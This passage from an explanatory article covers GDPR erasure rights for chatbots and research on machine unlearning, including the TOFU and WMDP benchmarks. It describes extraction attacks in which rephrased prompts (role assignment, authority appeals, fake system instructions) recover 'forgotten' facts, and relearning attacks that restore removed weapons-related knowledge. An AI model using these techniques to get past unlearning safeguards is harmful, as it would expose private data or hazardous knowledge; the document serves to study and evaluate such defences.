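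France's regulator, the CNIL, applied this test to chatbots in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It concluded that large language models are generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that if a model has memorised even a small amount of personal data, the law typically applies to it, including the rights to access, correction and erasure.

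If Hamburg's view spread, people could lose the right to access, correct or delete their data once a model had been trained on it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). Hamburg also concluded that a company may lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. Under the EDPB's approach, a regulator that finds unlawful training can order a company to erase part of the dataset, all of it or even the model, separately from any duties under the AI Act. The regulator must first weigh the harm, the amount of data and how feasible the order is, so one person's request is very unlikely to lead it to order a model erased.

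For someone making a request, the two positions are closer than they look. The CNIL extends rights to the model, but lets a company show that it can't identify the person's data there or that retraining would cost too much. The person may then end up with a filter on the output, and Hamburg also accepts that rights cover output. Holmen's complaint could therefore succeed in part under either view, since both treat a false answer about him as personal data. The dispute matters for his request for fine-tuning. The EDPB's test concerns people whose data went into training, and nobody has established whether the training data included any page about Holmen. The chatbot may have learned his home town and that he has three sons from such a page, or it may have guessed correctly.

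### Four ways to respond

A provider can delete the person's data from the training set, retrain the model without it, change the existing weights, or filter the product's output.

| Response | Cost | What it does for the person | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete source data | Low for a known email address, high for every mention | Satisfies an objection or erasure request for the dataset | The current model |
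| Retrain | A full training run | Extends erasure to the model | What a model can infer from other people's data |
| Change the weights | Little computing, some collateral damage | Can correct or suppress a false answer | Traces that may come back |
| Filter the output | Very little | Stops an answer quickly | The weights, and a record of the name |

Deleting source data is the response closest to ordinary data protection practice, but searching for a name finds namesakes and misses pages that describe someone without naming them. The CNIL recommends letting people supply details that would help find their data, such as a username or an image. It also suggests that chatbot developers ask the person for prompts that seem to reveal memorised data, then run their own queries on the model. If a developer can't rule out that the model memorised something, it should tell the person.

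Kolpakov writes in *The AI right to unlearn* that retraining for every request would guarantee compliance, but at "astronomical" cost. Handling requests in batches is more realistic. The CNIL's final recommendations allow developers to do this by retraining periodically, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. OpenAI's promise to the Dutch complainant works in much the same way, since the company will train new models anyway. The person still has to wait for the next model and for the old one to go out of use, which may take much longer than the three months the law allows. A developer that has released its weights can't recall the copies, although the CNIL suggests contracts that require customers to use updated versions.

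Retraining might not help Holmen. The training data presumably contained no report of a murder that never happened, so there was nothing of that kind to delete. A model retrained without any mention of him would have even less information about him. It might still respond to his name with a plausible Norwegian news story, even though it would have unlearned him perfectly under the formal definition.

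Noyb asked OpenAI to change the model's weights. OpenAI could fine-tune the model to give the true facts about Holmen, but it would have to train on more information about a private man who never wanted attention. Or it could train the model to answer that it doesn't know who he is, which protects him better but corrects nothing. Accuracy and erasure conflict here, and Holmen would probably prefer erasure.

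The EDPB mentions unlearning techniques, but mainly as voluntary extra protection. A company that trains on personal data without consent usually has to show that its interests outweigh those of the people concerned, and measures that go beyond its legal duties can help it do so. One of the EDPB's examples is a procedure for reporting memorised data and the circumstances that reproduce it, so that the company can try unlearning techniques. A company that relied on unlearning to satisfy an erasure request would have trouble proving that it had worked because, as Kolpakov notes, there is no consensus on what counts as successful erasure. Researchers have tried to develop tests of this using invented people. Edits for thousands of requesters might also gradually damage the model, as repeated edits did in image generators.

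### Filtering a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Others tried more names and found at least five with the same effect, listed in Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. Several belonged to people who had complained about false claims. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court, according to the software developer Willison (2024). Guido Scorza, then a member of Italy's data protection authority, said he had filed an erasure request under the GDPR, ZME Science reported.

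OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. It soon lifted that block but left the others in place, according to The Independent. Many people share the name, and for a few days ChatGPT could not write about any of them or help with a document that mentioned them. Willison found that the filter applied only to OpenAI's consumer apps. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still get responses that included the names, so the filter had not changed the models themselves.

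European law has accepted something similar from search engines. Bogen and colleagues explain that in 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that Google had to keep certain links out of searches for a person's name in the EU, but didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. A filter fits this precedent well. It is less suitable for someone who objects to a company holding their data at all, because the filter has to store the name it blocks. Scrambling the stored name helps a little, but anyone who can use the filter can still test names against it. ChatGPT's users found the blocked names this way, and so learned who might have complained.

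A narrower filter could let ChatGPT discuss Holmen without ever calling him a murderer, but OpenAI would need a record linking his name to the accusation he wants gone. According to PPC Land, the CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over lists of blocked names. A rule against stating that a private person has a criminal conviction, unless the chatbot can point to a reliable source, would have protected Holmen before he complained. This rule needs no list of names, but it would sometimes block true and useful answers, and somebody would have to decide who counts as private.

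### A phone number and a diagnosis

Bogen and colleagues point out that a retrained model can still produce a deleted phone number by chance. How likely this is depends on how many different numbers the model could produce.

Norwegian mobile numbers have eight digits and mostly begin with 4 or 9, which allows about 20 million combinations. A model picking among them at random would produce a particular person's number about once in 20 million attempts. Asking 1,000 times would give roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing it at least once. If it appeared three times in 1,000 answers, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the provider should suspect that the number is still in the training data or the weights.

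A model is much more likely to guess a missing detail that follows a pattern. If a company's office numbers differ only in the last two digits, a model that knows the pattern from colleagues' numbers has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing right. It could reconstruct a work email address in the form firstname.surname almost every time. Deleting one employee's address doesn't prevent this, and deleting everyone else's would go far beyond the request. A filter would block the address, but it would have to store it.

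Health information is more sensitive. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a retrained model infers a deleted person's health from details in the prompt, such as their address, and from the records of similar people still in the training data.

Suppose the model has learned from 100 people who match the description, including the person who asked for deletion, and 60 of them have a certain illness. The model would put the probability of the illness at 60 percent. If the person is one of the 60, removing their record leaves 59 out of 99, or 59.6 percent, so the answer is practically the same even though the record is completely gone. The model would also be wrong about the other 40 people, who might then have the same kind of complaint as Holmen.

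The other 99 people may have agreed to the use of their data, so the person has no obvious right to have it deleted. If a company stores the guess about their illness, the person can ask for that record to be deleted. Bogen and colleagues note that California's regulators treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. If the model can make the guess but the company hasn't stored it, there is no record to delete, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppressing the output may be more appropriate.

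Responsibility for the answer is also unclear. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a draft that has since been replaced, made the user, not the provider, responsible for personal data that a model inferred from details in the prompt, as opposed to data it had memorised. This makes sense for an employer who types in a job applicant's details to find out about their health, but the applicant would probably never learn of it. A chatbot that refuses to guess the health of named people would protect the applicant better than any deletion request, though it might also refuse a daughter who wants to understand her father's symptoms.

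## Testing forgetting on 200 invented authors

When someone like Holmen asks for deletion, outsiders don't know which pages about that person the model learned from, so they can't check whether it has forgotten those pages. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing the people. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. It is meant to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article.

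GPT-4 wrote the material. In a first attempt with little guidance, it gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". The researchers then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance and drew title words from a list of real books. They fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 questions. To measure what the models had learned, they used ROUGE-L, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, scored 0.36 before the fine-tuning and 0.98 after it. A model that knows nothing about the authors can still match about a third of the words, because the correct answers tend to repeat the author's name and other words from the question.

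The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions) and keep the rest. The models learn about the authors only during fine-tuning, so researchers can make the retrained reference with little compute by fine-tuning the original model again without the forgotten authors. For a real person whose data went into the main training run, they would have to repeat that whole run. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that TOFU provides the forget set, while a developer who receives a real request has to find it.

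### The forget-quality score

TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference through the probabilities they give to answers written in advance. For each question there is a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. The truth ratio is

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens in the answer. Taking this root stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Using a paraphrase matters because fine-tuning makes the exact original wording especially probable. Suppose a model gives the paraphrase 0.6 per token and the wrong answers 0.3 on average. The ratio is 0.5, so the model favours the truth. A model that has never heard of the author might give 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9.

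The reference model's ratios vary from question to question because some true answers happen to sound more likely than the false ones. The benchmark therefore uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the two models' whole sets of ratios. For every possible cutoff, the test calculates the share of each model's ratios below it, and then takes the largest difference between the two shares. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the models differ.

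With n questions for each model, the difference crosses that threshold when it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). For 40 questions this is 0.30, so the two models can differ by 12 questions out of 40 at some cutoff without failing the test. For 400 questions it is 0.096. The same difference can therefore pass on the small forget set and fail badly on the large one.

With 40 questions, a forget quality of 0.999 means that the largest difference was at most 3 questions, so the test found no sign that the models differ. The score is not the percentage of material the model has forgotten. Scores of 0.919 and 0.766 correspond to differences of 5 and 6 questions, and these gaps are too small to rank methods by. Maini and colleagues compared two models that had never seen the 40 questions and got 0.77 in one case and 0.99 in another.

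A model that produces gibberish can also get a high score, because it may give all answers similar, very low probabilities, which resembles ignorance. TOFU therefore also reports model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores for the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. With a harmonic mean, one very low score pulls the whole figure down.

Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out the retrained reference, so a model can pass by refusing to answer.

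### Why gradient ascent wrecks the model

In ordinary training, the algorithm lowers the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for question x. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

Reversing training lowers the log probability of the correct token, which has no lower limit because it goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. A language model turns a raw score for each possible token into a probability, and the training signal on the correct token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. In ordinary training, the signal fades as p approaches 1. In reverse, it grows as p falls, with 1 − p rising from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. The method therefore applies the strongest signal to answers that the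 model has already stopped giving, and every step changes weights that the model also uses for everything else.

Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three variants. Two add a term that protects the remaining data, and the third trains the model to say that it doesn't know. With a forget set of 2 authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05 on either model. With larger forget sets, some methods did, but the resulting models were unusable. In some cases, after only two passes through the forget set, the models began to produce gibberish, such as an answer that ended by repeating the word "running".

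Unlearning did the most damage to knowledge close to the target. When one of the variants unlearned 10 authors, the model's performance fell most on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. Image generators show the same pattern when removing one concept damages similar ones.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent can work briefly. When they used it to make a model forget 2 authors, checking after every step, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed. A developer would have to stop at the right step, which varies from case to case without any clear pattern.

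Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), comes from a common way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats each answer in the forget set as rejected:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

Here π_ref is the probability from the original model, before unlearning, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight:

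W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, π equals π_ref and W is 1, so NPO behaves just like gradient ascent. As the model forgets, W shrinks and the updates weaken. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was originally, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. W falls more slowly with a smaller β. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as probable, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

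Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of that number. After a long run of NPO, ten times as many steps therefore adds only a fixed amount. The proof doesn't cover language models, but experiments on a 7-billion-weight Llama model were consistent with it. When the task was to forget 20 authors, NPO combined with further training on the retain set was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving utility. With some tuning, it also passed the test when the forget set was 50 or 90 percent of all authors.

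Training on the retain set unexpectedly improved forgetting as well as utility. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent but wrong answer, as the reference would. When they gave the retain-set training too much weight, forgetting got worse again.

Several variants followed. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model, so it slows unlearning according to how probable the answer is now, instead of how far that probability has fallen. AltPO also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers. RMU, developed to remove weapons-related knowledge, disturbs the model's internal activity on the topic it is meant to forget.

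In *OpenUnlearning* (2025), Dorna, Mekala and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, using a combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO got 0.53, close to the retrained reference's 0.58, while NPO got only 0.15. NPO's utility was almost perfect, but its privacy score was 0.06 against the reference's 1.00, because tests could still detect that the forgotten examples had been in the training data. The ranking changed with how the scores were combined, so it is not very informative.

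Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models on the forgotten information in various forms and 30 without it, then checked how often each measure gave a higher score to a model that had the knowledge than to one that didn't. The truth ratio did so 95 percent of the time and ROUGE only 79 percent, where chance would be 50 percent. The truth ratio did much worse as evidence of lasting removal, because with further training on the information, many models that had passed recovered it faster than the reference model did.

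### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

Forget quality depends on the probabilities of prepared answers, so it can't show how a model responds when someone rephrases the question or pressures it. Dorna and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models as much as tenfold. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), by researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, describes a broader attempt to recover forgotten answers. Microsoft Research followed with a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

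They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion weights, on all 200 authors and then applied six unlearning methods. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the model's weights. The other two leave the weights alone and add to the model's input. SPUL adds a few learned embeddings, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer to the question.

The forget quality of the two input-based methods fell as the forget set grew from 2 authors (40 questions) to 20 authors (400 questions). SPUL's dropped from 0.266 to about 0.001, and ICUL's from 0.405 to 0.006. Gupta and colleagues read this as a collapse, but a larger forget set also makes the test more sensitive. Forget quality is a p-value, and SPUL's scores correspond to a largest difference from the reference of about 0.23 with 2 authors and about 0.14 with 20. By this measure, SPUL came closer to the reference as its score fell.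 It was still a poor method, with less than half the utility of NPO, SimNPO, AltPO or RMU.

The four methods that change the weights did much better, and only these were used in the main experiment. The experiment used the smallest forget set, 40 questions about 2 authors, because the procedure needs a lot of computation. A second language model rewrote each question in eight ways intended to get around the unlearning, which gave 320 responses per method. A third model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the TOFU answers, scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. When an attempt failed, the second model reworded the question and tried again.

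The table gives the number of leaks out of 40 for each type of question, calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of question | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns the model a role | 30 | 32 | 31 | 35 |
| Appeals to authority | 33 | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| Imitates a system instruction | 35 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Direct | 31 | 32 | 32 | 33 |
| Hypothetical | 32 | 31 | 34 | 33 |
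| Multiple choice | 19 | 20 | 18 | 28 |
| Structured reasoning | 24 | 26 | 24 | 33 |
| Text to complete | 29 | 31 | 30 | 38 |
| Total out of 320 | 233 | 239 | 241 | 270 |
| Share | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |

Without unlearning, the same model leaked in 280 of 320 responses (87.5 percent). NPO, the most resistant method, therefore prevented 47 of those 280 leaks, and RMU prevented 10. According to the paper's abstract, methods with a forget quality above 0.91 leaked in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of responses, but the 84.3 percent figure is for RMU, whose forget quality was 0.765. The three methods above 0.91 leaked in 72.8 to 75.3 percent.

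The direct questions are close to what an ordinary user might ask, and they produced 31 to 33 leaks out of 40. If the judge is right, a model can have a forget quality of 0.999 and still answer most questions about the person it was supposed to forget. That would be a serious failure for a company relying on the model to handle a deletion request.

### How much of the leakage is memory

These numbers are hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues compared the unlearned models only with the model that had learned everything. They also had the retrained reference, since they couldn't have calculated forget quality without it, but they didn't put the same questions to it. The rate for a model that never saw the two authors is therefore unknown.

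A model that had never seen these authors could still have quite a high leak rate, because some of the questions are easy to guess. In the paper's main example of recovery, a model unlearned with SimNPO correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Another response that counted as a leak identified him as male. A model that had never heard of him could easily give both answers.

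The judge may also have counted wrong answers as leaks. To check, one researcher labelled ten responses by hand without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three cases, the judge counted a wrong answer as a leak. In one, the SimNPO model answered that Al-Kuwaiti's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this 0.739. The two sentences have almost the same structure, and 11 of the 14 words in the correct answer also appear in the wrong one. In the third case, the judge gave a score of 0.190, just below the threshold, to a response that did reveal the answer.

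Ten cases are too few to estimate the judge's accuracy. Even in a random sample, seven agreements out of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 35 to 93 percent. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose the cases to cover every method and question type.

As a second reason to trust the judge, Gupta and colleagues report that its scores correlate closely (0.924) with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, across all 1,280 responses. I think this is also a reason for doubt, because word overlap is what misled the judge about the parents' jobs.

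Maini and colleagues tested a Llama model before it had learned about any of the invented authors, and it averaged 0.36 on ROUGE-L. If the judge gives similar scores, a model that hadn't learned about them would often score above 0.2.

Retrying failed questions makes this more likely. If a model without the relevant knowledge crosses the threshold on 30 percent of attempts, at least one of five attempts would cross it 83 percent of the time, which is close to the rates in the table.

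But some of the leaks can't be guesses. One of the ten audited responses, from the NPO model, reproduced word for word a long sentence about how the other author's parents had influenced his writing. AltPO did the same with a sentence about the themes of his books, and correctly named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. These models clearly still contained some of the text they were supposed to have forgotten.

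The judge's scores for the same question correlated weakly or not at all from one method to another, with coefficients between −0.02 and 0.29. This is also some evidence against guessing, because if the leaks came mainly from easy questions, the same questions should have leaked in every model. Chance may explain part of the low correlation, since the second model could word each question differently for each method.

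SimNPO lowered the leak rate from 87.5 to 74.7 percent, but how well the unlearning worked depends on the retrained reference's leak rate, which is missing. SimNPO went only about a fifth of the way towards the reference if the reference would have leaked 20 percent of the time by the same measure, and almost three quarters of the way if it would have leaked 70 percent of the time.

The 320 responses also come from only 40 questions about two people, so the difference between NPO's 233 leaks and AltPO's 241 means little. Gupta and colleagues list the use of a single small model and invented biographies as further limits. These objections undermine the finding that about three quarters of the information can be recovered. A few verbatim sentences are still enough to show that high forget quality doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

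Evidence from inside the models also supports this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent or NPO seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it in layers near the end.

### Questions in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They discarded one poor translation and put the other 279 questions to all four models, without trying to pressure them. Of the 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95 percent) counted as leaks. German accounted for 16 of these, Spanish for 8, French for 5 and Chinese for 4. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none.

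This result may be less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers measured leaks differently. They used no judge and counted a response as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. If they compared the responses with the English answers, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with the right answer and would count as forgotten. The results fit this explanation, since the three languages with no leaks all use non-Latin scripts. The leak rate is also suspiciously low for a measure on which a model without this knowledge averaged 0.36 in English. The paper gives no figure for the model before unlearning, which would have shown whether the test can detect knowledge in these languages.

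### Why cheap methods can't generally match retraining

Even a perfect test wouldn't settle whether methods like NPO can match the retrained reference. In their basic form, gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO use only the forget set. Yu and colleagues argue that such methods can't match retraining in general, because their result depends on the order of the training data.

A simple case of gradient ascent on a linear model shows why. Suppose the forget set is a single example, a vector x of length 1, and the model's prediction for it is off by e. Each step of gradient ascent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the prediction by 2ηe. This multiplies the error by 1 + 2η, or 1.1 when η = 0.05.

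Two models that learned the same data in different orders might end up with errors of 0.10 and 0.11. After 50 steps, those errors would be about 11.7 and 12.9. The gap would have grown from 0.01 to 1.17, so no single retrained model could be within 0.5 of both. Stopping earlier would help, but the right stopping point differs for each model, and a method without access to their training history can't distinguish between them.

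Yu and colleagues found the same divergence in experiments with NPO, even though language models are not linear and NPO, unlike gradient ascent, slows its updates as the model forgets. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion weights was supposed to unlearn other material while keeping knowledge that included the TOFU answers. On a scale where 1 means no change to those answers, the model scored between 0.22 and 0.93, depending only on the position of the forget set in the training order.

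The order of training also affects whether a reworded question can bring an answer back. The researchers taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model a refusal and two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two wordings. They repeated this for six training orders. In four, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the other two, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. Because the unlearning method was the same each time, a developer could not have known from the method alone whether it would suppress a sentence or its meaning.

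TOFU experiments usually unlearn the invented authors straight after the model has learned them, which is when Yu and colleagues generally found forgetting slowest. A model would normally go through several more stages of training after learning about a real person, so a method may work better or worse on a real request than on TOFU.

The proof doesn't rule out every approach. Developers can also use the retain set, as the strongest version of NPO does, although for a large model it may be hard to collect enough of that data to protect everything else the model learned. They can also change the original training to make later unlearning easier. A developer who can do neither could promise something narrower than matching a retrained model, such as that the system won't reveal certain facts under specified tests. Those tests would need to compare the system with a retrained model where retraining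 is feasible, or at least with a similar model that never had the information, so that lucky guesses don't count as leaks.

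## Removing weapons-related knowledge from a language model

TOFU specifies exactly what a model should forget, because the material was written for the benchmark, but knowledge that could help someone build a weapon has no such clear limits. It appears in textbooks, research papers and code, next to material that doctors, chemists and security engineers need. Nobody can list all of it, and a public test of the most dangerous facts would help attackers. The standard benchmark therefore tests related knowledge that is less dangerous.

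### A proxy for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The question writers began with accounts of how an attack might proceed, then asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part, lies close to it or forms one component of it. Experts removed any question they thought sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. The 2024 version had 4,157 questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) used a version with 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

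A model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent by guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 0.698 therefore corresponds to knowing roughly 60 percent of the answers, and 0.269 to knowing roughly 3 percent. With 1,273 questions, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 0.226 and 0.274, so 0.269 is indistinguishable from guessing.

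Li and colleagues argue that a model that scores low on their public questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The first claim depends on how closely the public questions track the dangerous knowledge. To check this, they tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for the sensitive ones, but it covers one unlearning method, two models from 2023 and one question format.

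A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge when unlearning produced the score. The edit can stop the model from picking the right letter without removing the knowledge, or it can break the model completely. After three of the methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested on one model, the model answered 314, 314 and 313 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, which suggests that it was choosing the same letter every time. Its general knowledge score had also fallen to around chance. These methods would look like three of the most successful if judged only by the biology score.

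### Pushing activity towards a random direction

Li and colleagues first published a method called CUT, which pushed a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice. They found the direction to push in by comparing the model's activity when it was told it was a novice and when it was told it was an expert. The later version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses a random direction instead. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), RMU is still one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

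A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state. RMU works on the hidden states at one layer. Before training, the developer draws a random vector u of length 1 and chooses a scale c. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss in two parts:

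L = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h_old(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the hidden state in the model being trained, and h_old(x) is the hidden state in a frozen copy of the original. The forget term pulls the hidden states of hazardous text towards the fixed point c·u. The retain term penalises any change to the hidden states of ordinary text, with weight α.

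Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 6.5, so the target is (3.9, 5.2). A token of hazardous text at (2, −1) adds 1.9² + 6.2² = 42.05 to the loss. A token of ordinary text that has drifted from (1, 0.4) to (1, 0.5) has a squared distance of only 0.01, but multiplying by an α of 1,200 makes it add 12. Training therefore changes the hidden states of hazardous text a lot and those of ordinary text very little. Ataee and Triantafillou used these values of c and α. The developers of CUT needed to change only three layers, which allowed them to apply it to a model with 34 billion weights.

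After successful training, all hazardous text ends up near the same point, whatever its topic. The later layers therefore get almost the same input for every hazardous question and can barely distinguish between them. Dang and colleagues show that the model's scores for the next token then become partly random. The model has low confidence in any particular word and produces wrong or nonsensical answers. Their proof assumes that training brings every hazardous token close to c·u.

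That assumption can fail if c is too small. Dang and colleagues found that training doesn't converge when the hidden states of the forget text are longer than c, which happens in the middle and later layers. Their adaptive version of RMU scales c with the length of those hidden states.

In the 2024 experiments, CUT reduced the biology accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent. The model's score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Three older methods left biology accuracy between 45 and 60 percent. Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would bring back an answer, tested on one question from each of two subjects, failed after 2,500 steps, though it had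 succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50.

Later tests on models unlearned with RMU were much less encouraging. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that restored biology accuracy without changing any weights. Accuracy reached 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

### Results on four models

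Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The table shows results for RMU and its adaptive version. The last two columns give the accuracy each model lost through unlearning and the accuracy it regained after a small, fixed amount of further training on hazardous text, both averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | Method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Average lost | Average regained |
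|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | RMU | 0.623 | 0.372 | 0.553 | 0.547 | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive RMU | 0.623 | 0.263 | 0.553 | 0.488 | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 0.645 | 0.274 | 0.602 | 0.511 | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| Zephyr-7B | Adaptive RMU | 0.645 | 0.639 | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 0.698 | 0.329 | 0.663 | 0.643 | 0.276 | 0.274 |
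| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive RMU | 0.698 | 0.269 | 0.663 | 0.604 | 0.308 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-32B | RMU | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.808 | 0.818 | none | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-32B | Adaptive RMU | 0.815 | 0.745 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive version of RMU reduced biology accuracy to chance but lowered the general-knowledge score by 6 points. Plain RMU lowered that score by only 2 points but left biology accuracy at 0.329, clearly above chance.

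Unlearning barely worked on Qwen3-32B. Biology accuracy fell from 0.815 to 0.745, which by the formula above means that the model could still answer about 66 percent of the questions without guessing, down from 75. The true drop may be slightly larger, because ten of the other eleven methods left Qwen at about 0.83, a little above the score recorded for the original model. The remaining method reduced Qwen's accuracy to chance on everything, including general knowledge.

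This doesn't show that bigger models resist unlearning. In 2024, CUT lowered the 34-billion-weight Yi model's score from 76.3 to 30.9 percent, while its MMLU score fell from 72.9 to 69.0. Ataee and Triantafillou list one set of settings for each method, apparently for all four models, and a scale or learning rate that suits an 8-billion-weight model may be far too weak for Qwen. The results are also hard to predict, since on Zephyr the adaptive version did almost nothing while plain RMU worked.

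### What relearning brings back

Wherever RMU or its adaptive version had worked on the three smaller models, further training restored 97 to 99 percent of the lost accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, biology accuracy recovered from 0.269 to 0.687, almost the original 0.698. On Qwen, the small loss disappeared entirely.

The models that regained little of the removed knowledge were mostly ones that unlearning had badly damaged. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.247 on biology, but its MMLU score had dropped from 0.663 to 0.269.

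In these tests, however, the further training used hazardous text, so the model could have learned the facts again. Two kinds of evidence suggest that most of them were still in the model. The survey on cyber defence reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts into two groups that shared as little information as possible. They made the model unlearn both groups, retrained it on one and tested it on the other. With Llama-3.1-8B, RMU lowered biology accuracy from 64.0 to 26.7 percent, and retraining raised it to 49.8 percent on the facts left out of the retraining. This version of RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5, so some of the recovery may come from repairing its general ability to answer questions.

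The cleanest control is a retrained reference, but making one for weapons-related knowledge would mean repeating the main training, so Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, got their controlled results on TOFU. They measured forgetting by extraction strength. For a question whose correct answer has |y| tokens, one gives the model the first k tokens of that answer and checks whether it completes the rest exactly:

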